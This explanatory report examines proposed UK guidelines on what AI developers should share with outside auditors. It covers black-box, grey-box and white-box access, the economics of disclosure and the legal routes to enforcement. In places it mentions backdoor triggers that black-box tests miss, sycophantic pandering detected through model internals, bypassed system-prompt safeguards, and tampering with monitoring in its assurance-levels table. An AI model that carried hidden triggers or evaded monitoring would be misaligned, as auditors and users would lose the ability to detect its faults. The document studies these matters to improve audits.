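# Government-backed guidelines for information sharing between AI developers and assurance providers: what they can achieve

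## What AI auditors need to know and why they are often not told

Information-sharing guidelines for AI assurance are non-binding documents that describe what information a company should give an outside firm checking its AI system, when, and under what safeguards. The UK government proposed such guidelines in September 2025, after assurance firms reported that they often could not get the information they needed. Some legislatures have given auditors a legal right to access, while the companies that build the most advanced models have mostly offered access on terms they choose. How much a guideline can improve an audit depends on what the auditor needs to see and why the company has not shown it.

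### Who buys AI assurance and who supplies it

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The term covers both a consultant's review of a bank's risk procedures and a laboratory's attempt to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon. An audit is narrower because the auditor judges a system against stated criteria, such as a law, a standard or the developer's own claims.

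*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the first survey of the British market by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance goods and services, but only 84 specialised in it. The specialists sold mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceutical companies, where assurance was already part of the business, and most buyers wanted to protect their reputations. Researchers at Imperial College London found that defence and security bodies have further reasons to use outside providers, since they lack skilled staff and want independent tests, and that they also need a way to assess what AI vendors tell them.

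AI developers were the largest group of suppliers, accounting for 225 of the 524. DSIT suggested that this was because developers are close to the process that produced the model and know its risks better than an outsider can. Yet members of the public in the department's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit to make. An independent firm can provide assurance in the developer's place, but only if it learns some of what the developer knows.

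Suppose a software company (the developer) trains a model that scores job applications, and a supermarket chain (the deployer) uses it to decide whom to interview. If the supermarket pays an outside firm to test the tool for bias, that firm is the assurance provider and the supermarket is its client. If the software company commissions the test instead, to reassure its customers, then the developer is the client.

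It matters who the client is, because the client may not have the information the auditor needs. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes gaps on both sides. An employer may not know whether the people in a hiring tool's training data resemble its own applicants, and a developer may not know how its customers use the tool. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) concludes that an auditor may need access from several companies to judge one system. A guideline addressed only to clients would not help the supermarket's auditor get training records from a company outside the contract.

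### What an assurance job may require

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sorts the information into five categories. Counting training data separately from the system's other inputs makes six:

- Intended use and limits. An auditor cannot call an output a fault without knowing what the system is for. A tool for ranking warehouse applicants may work well for that purpose and badly for choosing managers.
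- Training data, the material from which the model learned. Disclosure can range from a list of excluded sources to a full breakdown of the dataset with permission to run searches on it.
- Inputs and outputs in use, including the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before any user's question.
- The model itself, meaning the algorithm that produced it and its parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted.
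- Monitoring and change records, which show how the firm watches the system after release and what it has since updated or repaired. They also tell the auditor whether the version it tested is the version people use.
- Governance documents, which describe who approves a release and who answers for a failure.

Few audits need all six in full. A bias test on the hiring tool requires outputs and some knowledge of the applicants, while a review of management procedures may require little more than documents. But the details can change how an auditor interprets a result. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that fails to answer a dangerous question. The model may lack the knowledge, or its system prompt may forbid the answer. An evaluator who sees only the failure could record the model as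 safe when a user who got around the system prompt could still obtain the answer.

Findings from the developer's internal tests also let an outside auditor spend its time on what the developer has not tried, as *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out. The paper also notes that knowing the developer's methods can save the auditor time. If the people who rated a model's answers during training came from one narrow group, the auditor knows which biases to look for first.

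### From documents to the inside of the model

Access to the system itself also varies. At the lower end the auditor reads documents and never touches the system. With black-box access it can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. With white-box access it can inspect the model's inner workings, including its parameters and the internal activity that each input sets off, and can retrain the model experimentally. For the invented hiring tool, the difference might look like this:

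| What the auditor has | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | The training data covered applicants from a single region | The live tool marks down career breaks, although its documentation rules this out |
| Black-box access | Two applications that differ only in the name receive different scores | A secret phrase planted in an application produces the top score |
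| White-box access | The model infers each applicant's sex and relies on it, although its scores pass a simple statistical test | The developer trained the model on private records it had no right to use |

The secret phrase is an example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Black-box testing is poorly suited to finding backdoors because the number of possible inputs is vast and the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Even a rare fault with no hidden trigger is hard to find by chance. If the tool goes badly wrong on one application in 10,000, an auditor who submits 1,000 random applications has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, and would need to submit roughly 30,000 for a 95% chance. Random testing might never reveal a backdoor whose trigger is a phrase nobody would type by accident.

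*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any AI audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. An auditor who can query the system sees what it does, instead of relying on documents that describe what the developer believes or wishes to convey about it. Casper and colleagues accept that such queries are useful but warn that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

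Casper and colleagues illustrate what inner access adds with the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user. To find out whether a model answers differently once a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal, an auditor without inner access can only collect example answers and look for a slant. Inner access also lets the auditor test whether a classifier can recover the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If it cannot, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way, including in conversations nobody has tested. They concede that the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect.

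Many arrangements fall between the two. Grey-box access gives the auditor a partial view, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. The auditor can then estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear.

White-box access typically leaves out the training data, and inspecting parameters does not tell an auditor how the developer chose that data or what the developer's own tests found. Casper and colleagues therefore treat access to this kind of contextual information as a separate category, which they call outside-the-box access. Their examples include researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and sexual content and material related to child abuse that others had overlooked. A guideline that asked only for "deeper" access to models would not cover this information. Auditors also need enough time. Charnock and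 colleagues observe that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed.

Outside testers of the most advanced models have usually had low levels of access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access remains at the developer's discretion, and testers rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation, although developers acknowledge that they rely on such information to be confident in their own safeguards. Charnock and colleagues, publishing the same month, report some improvement. In some recent evaluations, testers could see the model's written reasoning and had more time, but Charnock and colleagues too call the access inconsistent and much of the information unverifiable.

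### Why companies hold information back

Commercial secrecy is the obvious reason developers withhold information from auditors. A training dataset and the methods for cleaning it can be among a developer's most valuable assets, and an auditor who works for several rivals may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues respond that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to recruit researchers from their competitors.

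Security concerns have a firmer technical basis. Even the word probabilities from grey-box access can be enough to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. An auditor who has tested a model's safeguards holds a list of ways round them, which would be valuable to an attacker. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and letting auditors run approved analyses remotely, or by inviting them on site under a confidentiality agreement. However, making remote access both flexible and secure is still an open research problem, and setting it up takes staff time that a company may prefer to spend on its next release.

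Privacy is another reason to withhold information, because training data and usage records may contain personal details that an auditor does not need. The UK government warns that firms can share too much as well as too little. It also says that some firms have no established practice for recording how their systems work, so they have no records to share. Others do not appreciate the risks their systems pose, or do not know what an auditor would want. Assurance providers had not agreed on what they need either. In 2026 the trade association techUK, in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, still listed mapping providers' information needs among the tasks ahead.

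Fear of liability can also discourage sharing, because deeper access may expose weak performance or careless risk management and lead to bad publicity or a lawsuit. Encryption and confidentiality agreements can protect trade secrets from competitors, but they do little for a company that fears what the auditor may find. A company that suspects its system has a serious fault has more reason than others to limit an auditor's access, so voluntary sharing may work best with the companies that least need checking.

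Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks for developers, and point out that companies already submit to assessments the law does not require. These voluntary assessments are weak evidence, because they show that developers value some outside assessment when they choose the level of access, but not whether they would value a more thorough one.

A guideline can most easily help firms that do not know what to provide or that have poor records. Clear instructions would help the former and might prompt the latter to keep better records.

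### What the auditor cannot see

An auditor cannot always tell when a developer has withheld evidence. If the hiring tool's developer refuses to release its internal test results, the auditor can record a scope limitation, meaning a restriction that stopped it from getting evidence it needed for a conclusion. But suppose the developer ran ten internal tests, the tool did badly in three, and the developer sent only the other seven results. The auditor would have no reason to think the results were incomplete.

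Developers can also mislead without hiding any test. If they report only results from tests with every safeguard on, the model will look less dangerous than it is once a user bypasses the safeguards. Full reports and transcripts would reveal this, as would lasting access to the model, which lets an outsider repeat the tests.

A shared list of expected documents would help somewhat, because the auditor could see which ones were missing and ask about them. The list would not expose a false document or reveal a test that nobody thought to include. If the auditor's published conclusion does not state what access the auditor had, readers may also assume that a clean result from a shallow inspection came from a deep one. Casper and colleagues consider such audits potentially worse than none, because they can create unwarranted trust and discourage further scrutiny.

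### How access affects audit quality

Financial auditing offers a compact way to think about what better access is worth. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined quality as the joint probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Applied to a faulty AI system, this gives:

audit quality = probability of discovering the problem × probability of reporting it once discovered

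Better information mainly helps auditors discover problems. Whether they report those problems depends largely on their independence, meaning whether they are free to displease the client who pays them. For example, wider access might raise the chance of discovering a problem from 0.4 to 0.7 (hypothetical figures) but do little to change the chance that the auditor reports it.

| Chance of reporting a discovered problem | Quality when discovery is 0.4 | Quality when discovery is 0.7 |
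|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

The same improvement in access adds 0.15 to quality for a timid auditor that reports half of what it finds, and 0.27 for a frank one that reports nine-tenths. A timid auditor with better access achieves about the same quality (0.35) as a frank auditor with poor access (0.36). Improving both access and reporting adds 0.43, well above the sum of the two separate gains (0.31).

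The table also shows why the conditions of access matter. Suppose a developer opens its files only if it can veto what the auditor publishes. The chance of discovery rises from 0.4 to 0.7, but the chance of reporting falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so quality falls slightly, from 0.36 to 0.35. A guideline that secured more information through tighter confidentiality could leave the public no better informed.

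DeAngelo's formula covers real problems that an auditor catches or misses, but not false alarms. Fuller information can reduce false alarms too, because an evaluator with time and context can repeat a test before reporting a danger.

### Why quality is hard to measure

Outsiders cannot infer these probabilities from an audit report. A clean report may mean that the system had no fault, that the auditor overlooked one, or that the auditor found one and did not report it. Counting reported problems across many audits does not reveal the probabilities either. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 systems and raise no false alarms. They will report 63 problems if 100 systems are faulty and audit quality is 0.63, but also if 175 are faulty and quality is only 0.36. They leave 37 faulty systems unreported in the first case and 112 in the second. DeAngelo's full definition uses a "market-assessed" probability,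 and buyers do have to judge audit quality without observing it.

Accounting researchers therefore use proxies, measurable facts that should vary with audit quality. Some concern outcomes, above all restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Others concern inputs, such as the audit firm's size, fees, specialist knowledge or length of relationship with the client. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021) tested 14 proxies against alleged failings in 141 enforcement releases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and 153 investor lawsuits. Restatements performed best, predicting all six of the most common allegations. The most common allegation, with 200 cases, was failure to gather sufficient competent evidence. This fits the view that evidence is central to a good audit, but we can learn little from it about clients who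 withhold evidence, because an auditor can also fail by not asking for it. Most of the cases also ended in settlements, so no court tested the allegations in them.

Proxies for audit quality can give very different results. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the 46% deficiency rate that American audit inspectors had reported with rates of material restatement, which have mostly stayed below 5% since 2007. The inspectors examined how auditors worked, while restatements show whether the accounts turned out to be wrong. Doxey and colleagues prefer restatements as a measure and argue that researchers can estimate the risk of a missed error across a whole population of audits, even though nobody can observe it in a single audit.

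They also discuss a difficult case for their view, an auditor who does no work and approves every client. This auditor will usually be right, because serious errors are rare. They reply that the auditor's unreliability would show over time. But that requires errors to come to light eventually, as many accounting errors do through restatements. AI assurance has no settled equivalent of restatements, so an idle auditor of AI systems could keep a good record for longer.

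DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A review of archival auditing research*, add that audit quality is hard to separate from the quality of the client's own reporting. For AI, this means a careful developer can make a mediocre auditor look good. It also makes a guideline's effect harder to measure, because if the companies that adopt it are the ones that already kept good records, their audits may look better for reasons unrelated to the guideline.

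### The instruments available

Governments and companies can set expectations about access through several instruments, which differ mainly in what happens when someone ignores them.

- A guideline recommends what firms should do and carries no legal penalty of its own.
- A technical standard is a detailed specification, usually from a recognised standards body, that firms can adopt and others can check them against.
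- A contract creates duties that a court can enforce, but normally only between the parties who agreed to it.
- A code with legal effect explains how to meet a legal duty, and the law gives it some weight, for example by treating a firm that follows it as having gone some way to prove compliance.
- A statute is a law made by a legislature, which can impose duties on firms that never agreed to them and attach penalties for a breach.

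A guideline's advice can become binding through a contract. If a supermarket copies the guideline's list of documents into its purchase contract, its supplier must provide them.

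## The UK plan for non-binding guidelines

The UK plans to start with guidelines and leave stronger instruments for later. In its roadmap of 3 September 2025, the government named poor access to information as one of four barriers to a trusted market in AI assurance, along with uncertain quality, scarce skills and too little research into new methods. It proposed to find out what assurance providers need, write guidelines to meet those needs, and then look for ways to get firms to follow them. As of early December 2026, the work is still at the first step and no guidelines exist.

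### What the roadmap proposes

The government's evidence for the access barrier came largely from assurance providers. They know when a client refuses them access, but they also stand to win more work if access improves. The roadmap contains no count of refusals or estimate of how many audits they weakened. Without a baseline, it will be hard to tell whether a guideline has reduced the problem.

The government considered three remedies. The first is secure technical access, in which an auditor examines a system inside an environment that protects the developer's data. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried this in a pilot. The second is a transparency standard. The roadmap's example is IEEE 7001, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers issued in 2021. The government describes it as a requirement on all government-funded AI systems. That overstates its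 reach, because the institute is a professional association whose standards bind only organisations that adopt them or must follow them under a law or contract. The third is a set of government-backed guidelines that would give firms and assurance providers "shared expectations" about what to share.

The remedies can support one another. A secure environment makes it less risky to show an auditor a training dataset, but someone still has to decide that the auditor should see it. A guideline could settle that question and recommend the secure environment as the way to provide access.

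Under the roadmap, a consortium will first map the information that providers need for different types of assurance service. This map will inform best practice guidelines, meant to set expectations "up front", before a job begins. The government then "will explore levers to implement these best practices". The roadmap names no levers and gives no date for the guidelines, so it firmly commits only to the mapping.

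To raise the quality of assurance providers, the government favoured certifying or registering individual professionals in its roadmap over certifying their methods or accrediting their firms, because it judged the market too immature for the other two options. This choice may also improve access, since a developer has more reason to share its files with someone who could lose a professional registration for leaking them.

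### Progress since September 2025

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it for an initial year. The other founding members are the UK Accreditation Service, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which researches the social effects of data and AI) and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall. No AI developer belongs to this core group. Companies contribute through an advisory group that techUK leads. This makes it harder for developers to write the list in their own favour, although they will have to supply much of what is on it.

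Information access is one of the consortium's five workstreams. According to BCS, the workstream will map what information different assurance activities require, identify the barriers and inform the later guidelines. Its first-year deliverable is "Requirements on information access", where "requirements" means what auditors need, not duties on anyone. If the consortium keeps to its first-year schedule, this document should appear by mid-2027, with the guidelines to follow later.

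techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for an event in London on 28 September, described the mapping as under way. One session was to work through what good information sharing between developers and assurance providers looks like in practice and "where the sticking points remain". A year after the roadmap, then, the basic content of a guideline was still open. Buckley (2026), in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a techUK paper of 30 November, called delivery of the roadmap "well underway", citing the consortium's work on the profession and a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. The paper also asks regulators to publish shared expectations for AI assurance that the market can build to.

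In July 2026 a new prime minister broke up DSIT, the department that wrote the roadmap, and spread its functions across government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, but did not mention AI assurance. Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* reported that BCS was "awaiting official confirmation" of where the consortium would sit. Narayan stayed on as AI minister, in a post that spans the Cabinet Office and the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Two months later techUK still named DSIT as the consortium's supporter.

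The Cabinet Office is the most likely owner of the plan, since it now holds AI strategy, but no public announcement appears to have confirmed this. Ownership will affect how the government can encourage companies to follow the guidelines. The Cabinet Office has long set purchasing policy for central government, so it could write a guideline into public contracts more easily than a business ministry could.

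### Whom the guidelines would address

The plan's documents differ on who should provide the information. The roadmap promises guidelines for "firms using assurance services", and BCS describes the audience as "firms commissioning assurance". In June 2026, techUK wrote of what providers need "from their clients". By September, techUK was describing a map of the information developers need to give providers.

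When a developer commissions an audit of its own model, these descriptions refer to the same company. They refer to different companies when the supermarket from the earlier example commissions an audit of the hiring tool it bought, because the supermarket is the client but another company has the training records.

Many British organisations are in the supermarket's position. Buckley notes that most operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and transport companies, buy AI instead of building it. There are better figures for finance, from the fourth joint survey of the sector by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, those that matter most to a firm's business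 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

In the previous survey, in 2024, only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it. The Bank and the FCA attributed this largely to models from outside suppliers. Firms may understand less than they reported, because a firm cannot easily know what a supplier has left out.

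More recent evidence suggests that the difficulty persists. MLex (2026) reported that the FCA spoke to around 140 financial firms during 2025 and found that they struggled to judge whether AI run by a supplier fitted their own approach to risk. These firms have compliance departments and a regulator that questions them, so a supermarket or a housing association would probably find this judgement harder.

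Some deployers would also struggle to get the information by asking. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises large technology companies' freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. It argues that responsibility should rest with those most able to prevent harm. By the same reasoning, a guideline on information should start with the company that holds the information.

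One solution is that the guideline could say that anyone who supplies an AI system should answer reasonable requests from a customer's auditor, even if they aren't paying for the audit. However, a foreign developer with thousands of customers might see little reason to follow British advice that carries no penalty.

The guideline could also advise deployers to secure access when they buy, because a customer has most influence before it signs. If the supermarket discovers two years into its contract that it has no right to see test results, it can only ask, and the developer has less reason to agree once it has made the sale.

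A third design relies on evidence that many customers can use. Buckley suggests that reusable assurance evidence can reduce cost and duplication for buyers and suppliers. As an invented example, suppose 200 customers each send an auditor, and each visit takes three days of the developer's staff time. The staff would spend 600 days answering much the same questions. If they instead spent 30 days on a single shared examination and half a day on follow-up questions from each customer's auditor, the total would be 130 days. A developer might therefore prefer a common process to separate negotiations.

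Shared evidence has its own weaknesses. The developer hires the auditor, which may affect what the auditor is willing to report. Examining the model would not show how the supermarket had configured the tool or whether its managers followed the scores blindly. The evidence would also go out of date whenever the developer changed the model.

### How a guideline could work without penalties

The simplest benefit of a guideline is shorter negotiations. The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that deals with AI suppliers went slowly because some suppliers knew regulated firms' compliance requirements better than others. Some participants expected the market to produce minimum standards eventually, but with opportunities lost in the meantime. Several suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology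 firms together to agree on such standards, though most participants did not see a need for detailed rules on AI.

This is the best available evidence that firms would welcome shared expectations without a law behind them. It concerns suppliers' terms in general rather than auditors' access, and the Bank did not measure the delays. Still, auditors' requests create a similar difficulty. If every auditor sends a different list of requests, the developer's lawyers and engineers must assess each one, whereas a common list would let them prepare most of the answers once.

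A guideline can also supply default contract terms. A model clause might set out the documents the developer will provide, the deadline for providing them, the form of access, the auditor's confidentiality duties and the procedure when the developer withholds something. The clause has no force until both sides sign, but a developer that wants to remove a term must propose the deletion and will usually have to give a reason. Without the clause, the auditor must justify every request.

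Defaults have the most effect when neither side cares strongly about a term, or when both would rather use a familiar document than pay lawyers to draft a new one. A developer that is determined to hide its test results will still strike out the clause requiring it to share them, and a small customer will often accept the change.

A clear list can also protect developers, because they can see what they don't have to share. A guideline could limit the security risk by basing access on the type of assurance work, which is why the consortium plans to map assurance activities separately.

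For a bias test on the hiring tool, the guideline could include an instruction for the developer to remove applicants' names and addresses first. If the guideline contained only one long list of information to share for every assurance job, cautious firms might refuse to send most of it and careless firms might send everything.

The remaining mechanism depends on people outside the negotiation. If everyone knows what a developer should normally provide, a refusal is easier to notice, and customers may wonder whether the developer is hiding something.

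### When silence counts against a firm

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained the logic of such suspicion in separate 1981 papers. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* covers sellers who know the quality of their goods. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* treats the same problem as one application of a more general theory. Both economists assumed that a seller can stay silent or hold back details but cannot get away with lying. They concluded that, under certain conditions, every seller except the worst will choose to disclose.

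Suppose five developers sell hiring tools that look alike. Allowing for their faults, the tools are worth £100,000, £80,000, £60,000, £40,000 and £20,000 to a buyer. Each developer has a test file that would prove its tool's value to an auditor. Buyers know the five values but not which tool has which, so they will pay a developer that withholds its file the average value of all the tools whose files are withheld.

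| Values of the tools whose makers are silent | What buyers pay for one of them | Makers who gain by opening their files |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000, £40,000, £60,000, £80,000, £100,000 | £60,000 | £80,000 and £100,000 |
| £20,000, £40,000, £60,000 | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| £20,000, £40,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 |
| £20,000 | £20,000 | None |

When all five developers are silent, the makers of the two best tools lose money because buyers value every tool at the average, so they open their files. This lowers the average for the remaining tools to £40,000, which gives the maker of the £60,000 tool a reason to do the same. The process continues until only the developer of the worst tool is silent, and buyers can infer that its tool is the worst. Economists call this unravelling, and it happens without any law requiring disclosure.

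The result depends on disclosure being free. Suppose disclosure costs each developer £25,000, including lawyers' time and the risk of leaking a trade secret. The makers of the two best tools still disclose and keep £75,000 and £55,000. But the maker of the £60,000 tool would keep only £35,000, less than the £40,000 that a silent developer receives. Three of the five developers therefore stay silent, and the maker of the worst tool sells it for twice what it is worth. More of them would disclose if a guideline made sharing cheaper, for example by setting standard confidentiality terms.

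Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the file exists. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that it can fail when silence might have an innocent explanation. This applies to AI because some developers have never kept the records an auditor wants. If disclosure is again free but each developer has only an even chance of having a test file, the makers of the £20,000 and £40,000 tools will hide any files they have, and buyers cannot distinguish them from honest developers with nothing to show. Buyers will therefore pay a silent developer about £51,400.

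If a guideline leads developers to keep better records, so that each has a 90% chance of having a file, the excuse of having none becomes less believable. The price that buyers pay a developer that discloses nothing then falls to about £34,300. The maker of the £40,000 tool now gains by disclosing, and only the maker of the worst tool still hides its file. In this example, the guideline leads a developer to disclose its file just by making record-keeping normal.

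Buyers must also notice when a seller withholds information and draw the right conclusion, which they often fail to do. In a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people receiving information were not suspicious enough when senders withheld it. Alan Mathios found something similar in a 2000 study of salad dressing in American supermarkets. Makers of low-fat dressings had put the fat content on their labels voluntarily, while many makers of fattier ones had not. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales, which would not have happened if shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles. Companies buying AI may be more careful than shoppers, but a first-time buyer may not know that it is normal to ask for a test file.

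The buyer also needs an alternative supplier. If only one developer sells a tool that works with the supermarket's software, the supermarket may buy it even if it suspects a fault. Participants in the Bank's roundtables expected switching between AI suppliers to become harder as firms build models into their core processes, which would weaken the pressure on suppliers to disclose.

Finally, the people who might act on a refusal have to learn of it. A developer that refuses an auditor in a private email does no harm to its reputation with other customers. The guideline would therefore have to ask auditors to list in their reports the items they requested and did not receive, and ask clients not to remove the list. It would also need to allow for good reasons to refuse, because a developer that withholds parameters for security might otherwise look the same as one that withholds bad test results.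 If the developer withholding parameters offers to let the auditor inspect them on its premises, readers can tell that its concern was security.

### How guidance can become an obligation

The government's most direct way to get suppliers to follow the guideline is through public purchasing. A department could make the guideline's list a condition of its contracts, as the government already does with Cyber Essentials, its basic cybersecurity certificate. A supplier could still ignore the guideline, but then it could not win the contract. If a supplier signed and then withheld a required document from the department's auditor, the department could seek damages for breach of contract.

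Ministers had not taken this step for AI by the summer of 2026. An MP asked whether DSIT had assessed the use of independent security assurance and adversarial testing in public purchases of AI. In a written answer from June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Ian Murray, pointed to EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for developers and deployers. The standard could bring some record-keeping into public contracts, but it covers the security of AI systems, not what auditors may see.

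In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want AISI to help set requirements for firms that assure AI in sensitive public uses, especially critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service to certify the firms that meet them. Their proposal concerns the competence of assurance providers, but purchasing rules could combine it with a duty on suppliers to cooperate. Without that duty, a supplier could refuse the access that a certified auditor needs to make full use of its skills.

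Private contracts can extend the same duties beyond the public sector. According to techUK, investors now ask for assurance evidence before investing, and purchasing teams have begun to treat AI governance as a contractual matter. A large bank could copy the guideline's clause into its standard terms, and its suppliers could pass the clause on to the companies whose models they use. At each stage, the buyer needs enough bargaining power to insist on the clause. The bank may get access to the hiring tool's developer, but that developer may not have the influence to get the same access from the laboratory that built the underlying model.

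Insurers can use prices to press firms to follow the guideline. techUK reports that some already consider a firm's assurance practices when they decide what to cover. An insurer could ask whether the applicant's auditor received everything on the guideline's list, then charge more or exclude AI losses if the answer was no. Although the guideline would not be binding, the answer would have legal consequences, because the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to give its insurer a fair presentation of the risk. If the business deliberately misleads the insurer, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse all claims. But insurers will only ask the question if they believe that auditors' access to information predicts losses, and they have little claims history to test this.

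Regulators can give guidance weight without issuing new rules. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, industry contacts and testing programmes. These examples show firms what a supervisor is likely to ask. If the FCA described an AI contract without audit rights as poor practice, many banks would renegotiate their contracts without the threat of a fine. Some participants in the Bank's roundtables had asked for such a publication. The approach works best in sectors with an active supervisor, and no one regulates supermarkets' hiring tools the way the FCA regulates banks. The shared expectations across regulators that Buckley calls for would narrow this gap for infrastructure companies.

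In a negligence claim, official guidance may also help an English court decide whether a firm took reasonable care, because it can be evidence of what a reasonable firm in the same position would have done. Suppose a developer changes its hiring tool and withholds the change log from an auditor, and the new version rejects suitable applicants. The developer would find it harder to defend itself if the government had advised firms to provide change logs.

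But guidance of this kind does not settle whether a developer was negligent. In *Bolam* (1957), a case about medical treatment, the judge told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of doctors is not negligent. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1997) that a court may reject such a practice if it does not stand up to logical analysis. A court could therefore find a developer negligent even if it followed the guideline, or not negligent if it had a sound reason to depart from it. The Highway Code has a firmer legal basis, because a statute allows either side to rely on a breach of it in court. Anyone suing over a withheld document would also need to prove that the auditor would have used it to find the fault, and that someone would then have prevented the harm.

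These routes could also change what goes into the guideline. Companies have little reason to contest a guideline that nobody uses, but they will lobby for a shorter list of information to share once contracts and court cases depend on it. Their lawyers may also advise them to share what is on the list and nothing more. The consortium would then have to choose between an ambitious guideline that stays voluntary and a modest one that buyers and regulators can enforce.

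### AISI's programme for frontier developers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a separate voluntary programme for companies that build the most capable models. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the technical practices and controls AISI considers most urgent. AISI argues that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers now emerge during development, before public release. The programme follows the prime minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for secure development with "appropriate transparency".

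AISI states that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hopes to establish best practice with industry, which could later inform formal technical standards. Those standards would give the guidance another way to have influence, because purchasers and legislators can cite a finished standard more easily than informal advice. AISI can also revise non-binding guidance as models change, which a legislature would find difficult to do with laws.

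AISI has spent three years testing advanced models and has a better idea than most public bodies of what a useful technical record contains. However, good development practice does not by itself give an outside auditor access, because a developer might keep excellent records of its training runs, as AISI advised, without sharing them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that supporting the wider assurance market would go beyond its current remit. Other recent commitments are also voluntary, including the ten Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies had signed by early December (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

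The division of work leaves some developers out. AISI's programme concerns frontier developers, while the consortium's guidelines are for firms that commission assurance. A software company that sells a hiring tool to a supermarket may be neither, even though it has the training records. It could reasonably conclude that neither set of advice applies to it, unless the consortium adopts techUK's broader wording and addresses developers as well as clients.

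## Published proposals for what an auditor should see

The consortium can draw on several proposals from 2026, in which researchers and evaluation organisations set out what an auditor should see, when and on what terms. Official texts had left these questions open. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues noted in January, does not specify what this means in practice. The proposals are mostly for frontier developers. A guideline for ordinary systems could borrow a good deal from them, but a company that sells hiring software has a much smaller budget than a frontier laboratory, and its auditors ask different questions.

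### Matching access to the conclusion

*Frontier AI Auditing* ties the access an auditor receives to how confident the auditor can be in its conclusions. The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, each adding to the access given at the level below. The paper's cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Access to the system | Access to the organisation | Duration and cost | What the auditor can still miss |
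|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Black-box queries to several versions, with the model's written reasoning and word probabilities; safety filters the auditor can switch off | Formal statements by the company, an organisation chart, a few interviews | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, part of the training data, interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs |
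| 3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of parameters, data and hardware | Several independently chosen audit teams; visits at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

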